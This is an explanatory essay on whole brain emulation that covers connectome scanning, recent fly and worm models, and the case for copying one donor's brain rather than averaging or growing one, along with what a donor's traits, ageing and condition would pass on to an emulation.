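# Whose brain to copy in whole brain emulation, and what follows if that brain is not healthy

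## What whole brain emulation copies from a brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a brain in software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the brain would have. Popular accounts often call this "mind uploading". The person who supplies the brain is the donor, and the donor's brain is the source brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain or, on the stricter definitions, an animal's brain.

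*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out definitions that the field still uses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the progress since then and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Many neuroscientists pursue it to learn how memory and decision-making arise from circuits, and clinicians would like to test treatments on emulations. Others hope for a backup of themselves, or for artificial intelligence modeled on humans.

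### The steps from living tissue to a running model

The work starts with recordings from living tissue. Researchers insert electrodes to record the electrical signals of hundreds or thousands of neurons, or they use fluorescent indicators that brighten when a neuron is active. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a method called optogenetics, and watch how the rest of the network responds. Researchers use numbers from the recordings in the model and later check the model against the recordings.

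Technicians next fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images each section. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron through the stack, and human proofreaders correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

Turning a connectome into a model requires conversion rules, which set the model's parameters from the scanned structure. A connectome may show that one neuron touches another at twelve places, but not how strongly the first drives the second or how much input the second needs before it fires. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fruit fly model with very simple rules. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of the connection, and the predicted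 chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits. Each neuron is "leaky integrate-and-fire", meaning that it adds up incoming signals while some of the charge drains away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals to learn better rules for predicting neural activity from wiring, then applying those rules to larger brains. In a worm or a larval fish, researchers can hope to record the activity and map the wiring of the same animal. They cannot record every neuron in a mammal, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain so for the foreseeable future. A human emulation built this way would take its wiring from the donor, but many of the rules for how that wiring produces activity would come from other species.

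In the last step, researchers run the model in a simulated or robotic body, within an environment that provides sensory input and responds to the body's movements. They compare the model's behaviour with the original animal's and use the mismatches to decide what to measure next.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces a system's behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal version, a system has a state *x(t)* that changes by the rule *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, where *I* is the input, and it produces an output *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if *F* is also the same as *f*, apart from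 a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Brains probably fail the strict test, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny initial differences grow until the original and the copy behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise the brain already tolerates. An emulation that met this standard would act as the donor might have acted on a given day, though not exactly as the donor would have.

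Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make up an answer, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

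The 2008 roadmap also distinguishes three terms. A brain emulator is software that models a brain's states and dynamics in fairly fine detail. If it is detailed and correct enough to produce the experiences of a mind, it is a mind emulation, and a mind emulation of one particular mind is a person emulation. The last two terms assume that software can have experiences, which is disputed. "Individual emulation" is a more cautious name for a model that reproduces one person's memories, skills and character. It also fits the roadmap's levels of success, which rank resembling a particular person above functioning like a human in general.

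### Copying without understanding

Whole brain emulation depends on the hypothesis that builders can copy a brain without knowing how the whole of it works. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. For example, if the brain uses synchronised oscillations to bind features into a single percept, a model with the correct neurons and connections would produce those oscillations even if nobody knew their purpose.

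Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that builders still need enough theory to recognise which data matter and to test the result. Emulation also requires scale separation, a level of detail below which the fine workings affect the larger behaviour only in aggregate. A laser has such a level, which lets engineers predict its light without following each atom, but a turbulent fluid has none. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain also lacks one. Most participants in the 2007 workshop guessed that the right level lay between networks of spiking neurons and chemical concentrations inside parts of cells.

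Doubts have grown firmer since, mostly because of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published its wiring in 1986 but still have not emulated it. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on brain emulation, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. His colleague Jeffrey Brown notes that researchers have not agreed on what would count as good enough. An experiment by Randi and colleagues, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, supports Deng's conclusion. The team stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also communicate by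 releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

In a review for the journal eLife of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper about simulated flies, one reviewer doubts that a catalogue of parameters taken from snapshot data will ever yield a working simulation. The reviewer cites the Blue Brain project, a large attempt at detailed brain simulation, as a failure to learn from.

The worm's record shows that wiring is not enough. It is weaker evidence against the 2008 hypothesis, which always included the firing properties of neurons and the states of synapses, because nobody has yet measured those throughout a worm. Nobody yet knows whether builders can find the right level of detail without first understanding what the circuits do. The answer matters for the choice of donor, because someone who copies a brain part by part, without knowing what each part contributes, has no obvious way to keep a memory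 and leave out a disorder.

### Why the scan destroys the brain

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be 50 nanometres or less across. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that tracing them would require a resolution of about 5 nanometres within each slice of tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging and scalp electrodes can monitor a whole living brain, but neither comes close to resolving a single neuron. Electron microscopes can resolve synapses, but only in fixed tissue cut into very thin slices.

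Newer methods reduce the labour but still destroy the brain. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer to swell preserved tissue up to about twenty times, so that light microscopes can pick out its connections. It also keeps molecular labels that electron microscopy mostly loses. X-ray microscopes can image thicker slices. Zanichelli and colleagues describe connectomics as inherently destructive work that begins after death. A donor therefore cannot survive the scan, and the builders must record any brain activity they want to know about while the donor is alive.

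### How far the work has come

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and date from September 2025, except for the mouse and human neuron counts, which come from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring at synaptic resolution | Activity recorded | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, in several individuals | about half the neurons | crawl and steer towards a chemical |
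| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain | reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain (female), whole central nervous system (male) | tens of thousands of neurons | predict activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million neurons | imitate pieces of cortex |
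| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex | very small areas, in patients | test whether computers can handle the scale |

Even the work on the worm is less complete than its table row suggests. The 1986 map took 15 years and combined sections from several animals, including a larva and a male. Later teams mapped single worms and found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that Zanichelli and colleagues count as a significant advance, covers 136 neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl. No worm simulation they reviewed includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the worm relies on heavily.

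Mapping costs have fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron and recent zebrafish work roughly $100. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Asimov Press now forecasts about five years and $100 million, citing expansion microscopy, coloured protein tags that tell neurons apart, and an automated tracing tool from Google. The McGovern Institute reports a more cautious forecast of 10 to 15 years. Storage is another obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would require one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) and a human brain more than two thousand times that.

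Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors for about five minutes of simulated time, at 1/120 of real speed. According to Asimov Press, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, although MRI cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation tested computers and copied almost nothing of that author's mind.

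### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that his team had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he claimed 91% "behavior accuracy" but did not explain how it was measured. A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding.

Eon Systems claimed much less in the technical account it published two days later. The team had connected an existing model of the fly brain to an existing model of the fly body. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body in a real fly, and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "go forward". Separate controllers, already trained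 to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly's visual system was also running, but Eon concedes that it had little influence on behaviour. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. Learning is largely missing, and Andregg acknowledges that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from later that month, argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's 302-neuron connectome to a virtual fly body, sending signals from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the creature walked like a fly. Since worms have no legs, the result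 does not show how either animal works, but it does show that lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful brain model.

The parallel with Eon is imperfect. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect the parts, whereas Eon itself describes hand-set links and imitation-trained controllers. Brunton and colleagues also asserted, without testing it, that a randomly wired network would have done as well as the worm's, and the eLife reviewers asked them to test this. One reviewer pointed out that worm circuits generate rhythms of their own, which the trained network may have used. Still, in both cases something outside the connectome coordinated the legs. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the lead author of the brain model, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy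 of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

Shiu's brain model deserves more credit than the video. In 2024, before anyone attached a body to it, the model predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar, which is evidence that wiring carries information about function. But neither Eon document describes a test of whether the model resembles the one female fly that supplied its wiring more than any other fly. Claims about uploaded worms have a similar gap. BBC Science Focus' *To upload a brain, scientists might have to destroy it first* points out that the best-known worm model draws on years of experiments with thousands of worms, so it is not a copy of any single worm.

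### Psychology and consciousness

Discussion of donors rests on the working assumption that a sufficiently accurate emulation would have the donor's psychology, with the same memories, skills, habits and temperament. If those traits depend on the brain's causal workings, an emulation that reproduces the workings should also reproduce the traits. Sandberg and Bostrom list other conditions that must hold, including that a computer can calculate everything in brain activity that affects behaviour, and that a model needs only some parts of the body. No experiment has tested whether an emulation would have its donor's psychology, even in an animal.

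Whether such an emulation would feel anything is a separate question. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation could be conscious only if mental states can arise in different physical materials, which many philosophers accept and others reject. Among the researchers the McGovern Institute interviewed, Ila Fiete thinks that transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible, but Alan Jasanoff doubts that even a full map of the brain's neurons and their interactions would easily explain why people have experiences. Caitlin Lienkaemper says that no theory of consciousness is yet good enough to make a test trustworthy in humans, and that a test that worked in humans might not work in a machine.

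## Whether an emulation needs one particular person's brain

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat a model that works like a human brain and a model that works like one person's brain as different achievements. They rank the possible achievements from an inventory of parts up to the survival of a person.

| Level | Name | What the builders have |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
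| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with a model component for each scanned object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | A model with the full range of human behaviour and the capacity to learn |
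| 5 | Individual brain emulation | A model whose activity is closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | A model that can fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | A model with the kind of conscious experience the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A model that is the original person, or a continuation of that person |

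Levels 1 and 2 are only data, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not count them as successful emulation. They mostly set level 6 aside because its criteria are hard to turn into tests. They also say it is unclear how those criteria relate to each other or to levels 4 and 5. For example, an emulation might well do an ordinary job without resembling anyone in particular.

At level 4 the builders compare the model with people in general, and at level 5 with one particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise it in its emulation. They also suggest training a snail or an insect, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation still gives the trained responses. Nobody has yet done this experiment. Their definition of level 5 specifies a "fully functioning" brain, which leaves open how to classify a faithful emulation of an impaired one.

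Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that a copy of a specific person would diverge from the original over time. Divergence alone would not return the copy to level 4, because the roadmap never required an emulation to match its donor's every action.

Level 5 corresponds to an individual emulation and level 4 to a generic one. A composite emulation takes its parameters from several people's brains. "Composite" describes the source of the parameters, while "individual" and "generic" describe the result, so the labels can overlap. A scan of one brain that missed the fine detail of its synapses might produce a generic emulation with a single donor. Eon's fly model is a little like this, because it has one donor but has not been shown to resemble that fly in particular.

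Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, he distinguishes high-fidelity, distorted and generic emulations. A high-fidelity emulation has much the same mental characteristics as the original person. Lower-fidelity ones might be humanlike without copying any particular person, or might do some human tasks but be alien in other ways.

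### What other brains can supply

Builders can learn conversion rules from brains other than the donor's. A rule might relate the size of a synapse to its effect on the receiving neuron. Experimenters can measure that relation in thousands of synapses from many animals and pool the results, because the rule describes a type of synapse rather than an individual one.

A brain's specific state includes which neurons connect to which, how strong each connection is, and anything else in the cells that lasting memories depend on. A person who grew up in Lisbon and a person who grew up in Seoul have the same kinds of neurons and, as far as anyone knows, the same rules govern them. One speaks Portuguese and the other Korean because their brains are in different states.

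Rules can make up for only some missing measurements of the brain's state. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that without recordings of activity, builders have to infer parameters from structure alone, which leaves many parameters unconstrained. Better rules would narrow the range of possible values, but builders still could not tell which of two faces the donor recognised unless the scan had captured the difference.

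Sandberg and Bostrom similarly would not call a model of a whole organism a true emulation if it were built from general physiological data on the species. They still list it as a milestone, because builders could make it more individual as scans improved.

How much the choice of brain matters also depends on the model's level of detail. For a model that represents only large brain regions and the pathways between them, the roadmap treats the wiring diagram as common to the species. John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, argued that capturing what is specific to one brain requires at least a network of individual spiking neurons, including the changing states of their synapses. Others at the workshop thought it would also require the ion channels and voltages in each cell's membrane. A coarse model could therefore use almost anyone's brain, but it would probably leave out what is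 specific to that person.

### The argument for a single donor

The case for copying one particular brain has four premises:

1. An adult's memories, skills and language depend on a specific arrangement of connections and other neural properties.
2. Facts about human brains in general are not enough to generate such an arrangement.
3. Builders cannot get a working arrangement by averaging those of different people.
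4. Builders cannot get one by starting with an immature brain and letting it learn.

If all four are true, a working adult emulation has to take its arrangement from one adult brain.

The least controversial part is that memory depends on a specific arrangement. The worm experiments suggest that this arrangement includes chemical signalling outside synapses as well as wiring, which would make it harder to copy but no less specific.

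An emulation of a specific individual needs that person's brain almost by definition, because no other brain contains their memories. The argument is much less secure for a generic emulation, which needs a workable brain arrangement but not any particular person's. The other premises amount to the claim that builders can get such an arrangement only from one particular person's brain.

### Averaging many brains

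A small example shows how averaging can go wrong. In the exclusive-or task, a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1. It should output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Network A solves the task with two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit adds the inputs and fires, sending a 1, if the sum reaches its threshold. The first has a threshold of 0.5, so it fires if at least one input is on (OR). The second has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only if both are on (AND). The output unit gives the OR unit a weight of +1 and the AND unit a weight of −1, and fires if the total reaches 0.5.

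Network B is identical except that the hidden units are in the opposite order. Its first unit is AND, with a threshold of 1.5 and an output weight of −1. Its second is OR, with a threshold of 0.5 and an output weight of +1.

Averaging the two networks position by position makes each hidden threshold (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1 and each output weight (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. The output threshold stays at 0.5.

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Output of A and of B | Output of the average |
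|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, both hidden units in the averaged network fire whenever either input is on, so the average has no AND unit. This doesn't affect the output, because both output weights are 0. The output unit never fires, even though both original networks work perfectly.

Something similar can happen inside a single realistic neuron. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Eve Marder and colleagues studied computer models of a neuron that differed in the strengths of their electrical currents. They averaged the current strengths of the models that fired one spike per burst, but a model built with those averages fired three. The combinations that produced one spike lay in a curved region of the space of possible settings, and their average fell outside it. So careless averaging can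 cause errors even in conversion rules, which should be the safest thing to pool.

The natural fix is to match the units before averaging. If the second unit in B does the job of the first unit in A, reordering B to match makes the two networks identical, and averaging them then gives the same network. Two hidden units have only two possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800, so trying every order soon becomes impractical, and builders need some independent way to tell which unit is which.

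Sandberg and Bostrom describe the worm *C. elegans* as eutelic, meaning that its nervous system has a fixed set of cells. Biologists have named each of its 302 neurons and can find the same one in another worm. Flies are less uniform, but anatomists can recognise many of their neurons in different individuals by position, shape and developmental origin. In a mammal's cortex, they can usually match neurons only by type. People have vast and differing numbers of cortical cells of each type, and no particular cell in one person has an obvious counterpart in another. People building an emulation could try to match cells by what they respond to, but they would need detailed recordings from living donors, and two brains may not divide up a task in the same way.

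Even if builders could match neurons perfectly across brains, differences in experience would still make averaging a problem. Suppose a matched neuron in two trained animals fires when its input reaches 0.5. In one animal, a bell excites it with a weight of 1 and a light has no effect. In the other, the weights are reversed. After averaging, both weights are 0.5, so the neuron fires at either signal, which it did in neither animal. If a third animal has learned to respond to a smell instead, each weight falls to a third, and no single signal makes the neuron fire. Even worms differ from one another in up to half of their synaptic connections, and human donors would also differ in their languages, home towns and acquaintances.

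Despite these examples, averaging may be harmless for parameters that vary little, or for circuits that work the same way in everyone. It looks least promising for what people learn.

### Why an average makes a good map

Averaging brains works in brain imaging. Researchers who scan many volunteers need common coordinates, so that a location in one brain corresponds to a location in another. Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux based their 1988 atlas on the post-mortem brain of one 60-year-old woman. Colin27, a later template from the Montreal Neurological Institute, combines 27 magnetic resonance scans of one man. The institute's MNI152 template averages software-aligned scans of 152 young adults.

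Colin27 averages 27 scans of one man's brain, while MNI152 averages scans of many people. The scans in Colin27 all show the same folds, so averaging removes noise and keeps the anatomy sharp, but any peculiarities of that man's brain become part of the standard. MNI152 is blurrier because folds differ between people, but it is a better guide to where a region usually lies. An emulation's builders could not use the Colin27 method to clean up a synapse-level scan, because they could scan the brain only once.

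An average of many brains works as a map because people generally use it to look up one place at a time. Someone who wants to know roughly where the visual cortex is can tolerate an error of a few millimetres, and that error does not affect the mapped location of the motor cortex. Everyone's brain also has the same large landmarks, so software can match them across brains, which is very difficult to do with single neurons. But a mind depends on a huge number of connections working together, so an error in one place can change what happens in others.

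The MNI152 and Colin27 atlases do not record the connections between neurons. At one-millimetre resolution, each uses a single brightness value to represent a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contains tens of thousands of cells. So although Colin27 is based on one person's brain, it is no closer to that person's mind.

Atlases can still help organise a model. Xiong, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Digital twin brain*, propose using them as a constraint to preserve the layout of the brain's networks. An atlas can show which regions a model needs and where to put them, but the builders must get what goes inside them from another source.

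### Emma, an imagined composite

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a fictional company in 2080, OpenMind, that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. The company then scans the brains of thousands of high-functioning volunteers and builds an emulation named Emma, setting many of her parameters to the average across the volunteers.

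At first Emma's processing is highly dysfunctional and barely coherent. Bradley and Saad consider it a stretch to credit her with any beliefs or desires at this stage. OpenMind adjusts her connections and other parameters by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis. It becomes consistent and coherent after the equivalent of roughly another million years.

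Bradley and Saad wrote the story as a thought experiment about how builders might wrong such a being, so neither Emma's confusion nor her recovery is evidence about what averaged parameters would do. It is still useful as a careful guess, and like the exclusive-or example, it treats the average as a poor mind. Emma becomes coherent through a very long search, and the story gives no reason to think that using thousands of donors instead of one shortened the search.

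The story also assumes that a composite would come before a copy of one person. When Emma appears, OpenMind is still far from able to upload a particular human mind. That order is plausible if scans miss so much detail that builders have to tune any emulation heavily. They would then lose the donor's memories anyway, so a blend might be a reasonable place to start. If scans and conversion rules are good, the order could easily be reversed, because one person's parameters already work together and builders who copied them accurately would have much less tuning to do.

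### Generating a brain from statistics

Builders could also measure how human brains vary across many donors and use the statistics to generate a new brain. They would draw each neuron's type, position and connections at random from the measured range. Unlike an average, a random draw gives every parameter a value that occurs in real brains.

Parameter values that are each realistic can still form a useless combination. In a population split evenly between network A and network B, each hidden threshold is 0.5 in half the members and 1.5 in the other half, and each output weight is +1 in half and −1 in the other half. If a builder draws these four parameters independently, there are 16 equally likely combinations, and only two of them (A and B themselves) compute exclusive-or, so one draw in eight works. If a brain needed ten such circuits to all be right, about one draw in a billion would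 work.

A better generator would sample related parameters jointly. In this population, a threshold of 0.5 always goes with an output weight of +1, and the two hidden units always differ. A generator that followed both rules would always succeed. To do the same for a human brain, builders would have to learn which of its trillions of parameters depend on which others. That would probably take scans of a great many people, so building a brain without copying any one person might require far more donors than copying one would.

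If a generator produced working adults, a convincing one might remember a childhood that nobody had, because adults have pasts. Such an emulation could meet the standard for level 4 and would be an individual of a sort, though not a copy of any real person.

Nobody has tried this with synapse-level data from whole human brains, but research on "digital twins" gives some idea of how far statistics can substitute for measurement. A digital twin brain represents one specific person and takes in new measurements from that person's living brain, as the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* explains. In "Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", a 2026 review for *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that such measurements are the fundamental limit on a twin's fidelity. Their "measurement-defined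 emulation scale" depends less on the number of simulated neurons than on how fine and complete the measurements are and how well researchers can keep them up to date.

Zhang and colleagues do not expect to map every synapse in a living person. They propose a hybrid approach, in which electron microscopy describes small areas in detail, statistical maps estimate cell types and circuits more widely, and an MRI scan of the person links the two. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that the review classifies current systems as partial counterparts, which reproduce some structure or activity without continuously tracking a brain. It also mentions a 2025 simulator that took in recordings from macaques in real time and distinguished waking from anaesthesia. Across medicine, a 2025 review found that only 18 of 149 studies of human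 digital twins met criteria for personalisation, updating and prediction.

A hybrid twin would represent one person's brain at the scale of an MRI scan, but its synapses would be based on population data. If memories depend on individual synapses, neither the statistical maps nor the MRI scan would supply that person's memories, so the twin might have their anatomy but no one's memories. It could still be adequate for medicine. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins*, a 2026 review, presents personalised models as a response to clinical methods that rely on population-wide trials and overlook differences between patients, and models can serve that purpose without containing anyone's memories.

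Even coarse-scale models are hard to make individual. Researchers who published a study in *Nature Neuroscience* write, in an article carried by MedBound Times, that most so-called brain twins are barely closer to the real brain than they would be with a random stranger's wiring diagram. This comparison is close to the roadmap's test for level 5, which is whether a model resembles its own original more than it resembles anyone else. It shows that building a model from one person's data does not guarantee that the model will reproduce that person's brain activity. Because the comparison concerns whole-brain models of living people, it does not show that a synapse-level scan would fail too.

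### Growing a mind from an infant-like start

Every adult mind developed from an infant's, so an emulated mind might be grown the same way. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares a generic emulation to an infant, which lacks an adult's skills and memories but can learn most of what people learn. An infant-like model would need a starting brain, rules for how that brain changes, and an upbringing.

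The instructions for a starting brain may be fairly compact. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or about 6 billion bits. Specifying which of 86 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes about 36 bits. With a few thousand synapses per neuron, a complete list of connections would take around 10 million billion bits, more than a million times the size of the genome. An efficient description would be shorter, since neurons often follow regular patterns and connect to their neighbours. But the genome still cannot contain anything like a full wiring list, so development, chance and experience must determine much of the detail.

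This arithmetic supports the premise that facts about the species do not fix an adult's wiring. It also suggests that builders who understood development could do without a single donor, because they would not need to start from an adult's wiring. But their rules would have to describe how neurons grow, form connections, and strengthen or lose them over many years. Rules for how a finished circuit fires, like those in Eon's fly model, would not be enough.

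The model would also need a body and an environment. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, and they consider a body important for any human emulation that runs for long. At 1/120 of real speed, the rate of the Fudan simulation, a simulated childhood of 18 years would take 2,160 years. Faster computers would shorten the wait, but builders might discover a mistake in the learning rules only after many simulated years.

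A more modest version of the idea is to let one part of an emulation learn to work with the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss this for the spinal cord, which holds learned control of movement that would be lost if builders scanned only the brain. Builders might scan one person's cord, attach the model to emulations of other people's brains, and rely on the two to adapt. This could take months of simulated time, comparable to rehabilitation after an injury, and the simulated body would be almost paralysed until then. Sandberg and Bostrom think this need not disturb personal identity, since people with spinal injuries remain themselves. Scanning the brain donor's own cord would be little extra work, because it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

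The spinal cord is a good candidate for a generic replacement because a new cord could relearn the job without the emulation losing the donor's memories of their life. Replacing the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, or the cortex with a generic version would be a more serious change. Builders might use shared parts in some places and still need one person's brain for most of what makes the emulation an adult with a history.

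If the goal is a generic adult, the reason to use a single donor is practical. A living adult's brain is the only known source of a complete set of parameters that already work together, although nobody has shown that averaging, statistical generation or growth is impossible. Growing a mind would avoid copying an adult's memories and habits, but the builders would still need a starting brain from an infant, several infants, or a model of human development. Any inherited vulnerability or early injury in that starting brain could affect everything the emulation later learned.

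## What the donor passes on to the emulation and its copies

A scan detailed enough to keep an adult donor's useful memories and habits would keep the rest as well. Any list of what would carry over is inferred from what neuroscientists know about living brains.

### What a scan would carry over

A good enough scan would capture the donor's memories, factual knowledge and language, including details such as passwords and grudges. Practised skills and habits rely on the cortex, the cerebellum and deeper brain structures, so most of them would be copied too, except for the learned control of movement stored in the spinal cord. If a donor always checks the stove twice before going out, the emulation would presumably want to check it too.

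Temperament and values are harder to locate in the brain, and neuroscientists have found no region that stores them. Values draw on memories, emotional reactions and habits of reasoning. Temperament seems to depend partly on widespread chemical features, such as how strongly neurons respond to dopamine and serotonin, which a wiring diagram records poorly. An emulation could therefore remember the donor's whole life but lack the donor's patience if the conversion rules reproduced this chemistry badly.

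A scan would also detect physical effects of ageing. An older brain has fewer synapses in some regions, and its signals travel more slowly where the insulation around the axons has worn away. The emulation would inherit the synapse loss, but it would inherit the slow signals only if the builders calculated each axon's signal speed from its measured insulation. If they gave every axon a standard speed, they would remove part of the donor's decline, possibly without noticing.

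The emulation would not age biologically unless its software modelled ageing. The economist Robin Hanson speculates in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, an upload might still go mad in some unknown way or lose the ability to learn. Its owners would then rely on backups from when it was younger.

### What the builders would have to supply

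A living brain constantly receives signals from organs that a brain scan leaves out. The adrenal glands release cortisol under stress, the thyroid regulates metabolism, and the ovaries and testes produce sex hormones. During an infection, immune cells release molecules that make people tired and withdrawn. The gut signals hunger and fullness through hormones and the vagus nerve. The scan might show the brain's receptors for these signals, but the emulation's builders would have to decide what signals to send.

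Hanson guessed that early models lacking details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions would probably go mad or attempt suicide, and that even an accurate model would do so without some connection to the world. Too little thyroid hormone, for example, can cause low mood and slow thinking in someone whose brain is otherwise healthy. If the donor had an untreated thyroid deficiency and the builders simulated a normal supply, the emulation might feel better than the donor did. If the builders set the level too low for a healthy donor's emulation, it might become depressed, and they could easily blame the donor's brain for their own modeling error.

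Other people are part of the setting too. Someone may stay calm largely because of a steady marriage, or work hard because colleagues would notice if they didn't. In one of Hanson's examples, an upload agrees to make a copy on the understanding that she keeps her spouse, job and possessions, while the copy starts from scratch. The copy would remember the marriage as clearly as the original does but would have to live without it.

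### The moment of scanning

A scan would probably preserve lasting states of the brain better than brief ones. Electrical activity lasts for milliseconds and stops when technicians fix the tissue. The builders would have to choose a starting pattern of activity for the emulation, perhaps one resembling deep sleep, so a passing thought or a flash of anger would probably vanish. A low mood that has lasted for months is more likely to survive, because it may come with changes in receptors and synapses that fixed tissue retains.

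Even a night's sleep visibly changes synapses. In 2017 Luisa de Vivo, Chiara Cirelli and colleagues used electron microscopy to measure nearly 7,000 synapses in the cortex of mice. The area of contact between neurons was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after time awake. Builders who used a synapse's size to estimate its strength would get different estimates from a rested donor and an exhausted one, and would need to correct for the difference.

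Drugs raise a similar problem. During long-term use of many drugs, neurons compensate by adjusting their receptors or their responses. A scan would capture the adapted brain, but the simulated body would lack the drug. The emulation might wake in withdrawal unless the builders also simulated the drug and gradually reduced the dose.

The donor's last days matter most. A dying person may be delirious, short of oxygen and on strong painkillers, and brain tissue begins to deteriorate within minutes of blood flow stopping. Hanson thought many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or heads are in cold storage after legal death, if the law made it easier to get permission to experiment on their brains. Such brains could have processing damage (harm from dying, preservation or scanning) on top of any illness the donor already had. The brain also needs time to store new memories,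 so an emulation might not remember the donor's final hours.

Technicians can scan a brain only once, but they could save the state of a running emulation as often as they liked. Carl Shulman notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that human productivity varies greatly with fatigue, distraction and boredom, so an employer might look for the moment when an emulation was at its best and save that state. For each short task, the employer would run a fresh copy from the saved state and delete the copy afterward. If the task required background reading, the employer could save a new state once the reading was done. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so.

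The same technique would make some features of the original scan less important. If the donor was tired when scanned, the emulation could rest before anyone copied it. Synapse loss and lasting changes of character would remain after the rest and in every later saved state.

### From the donor's character to the emulation's

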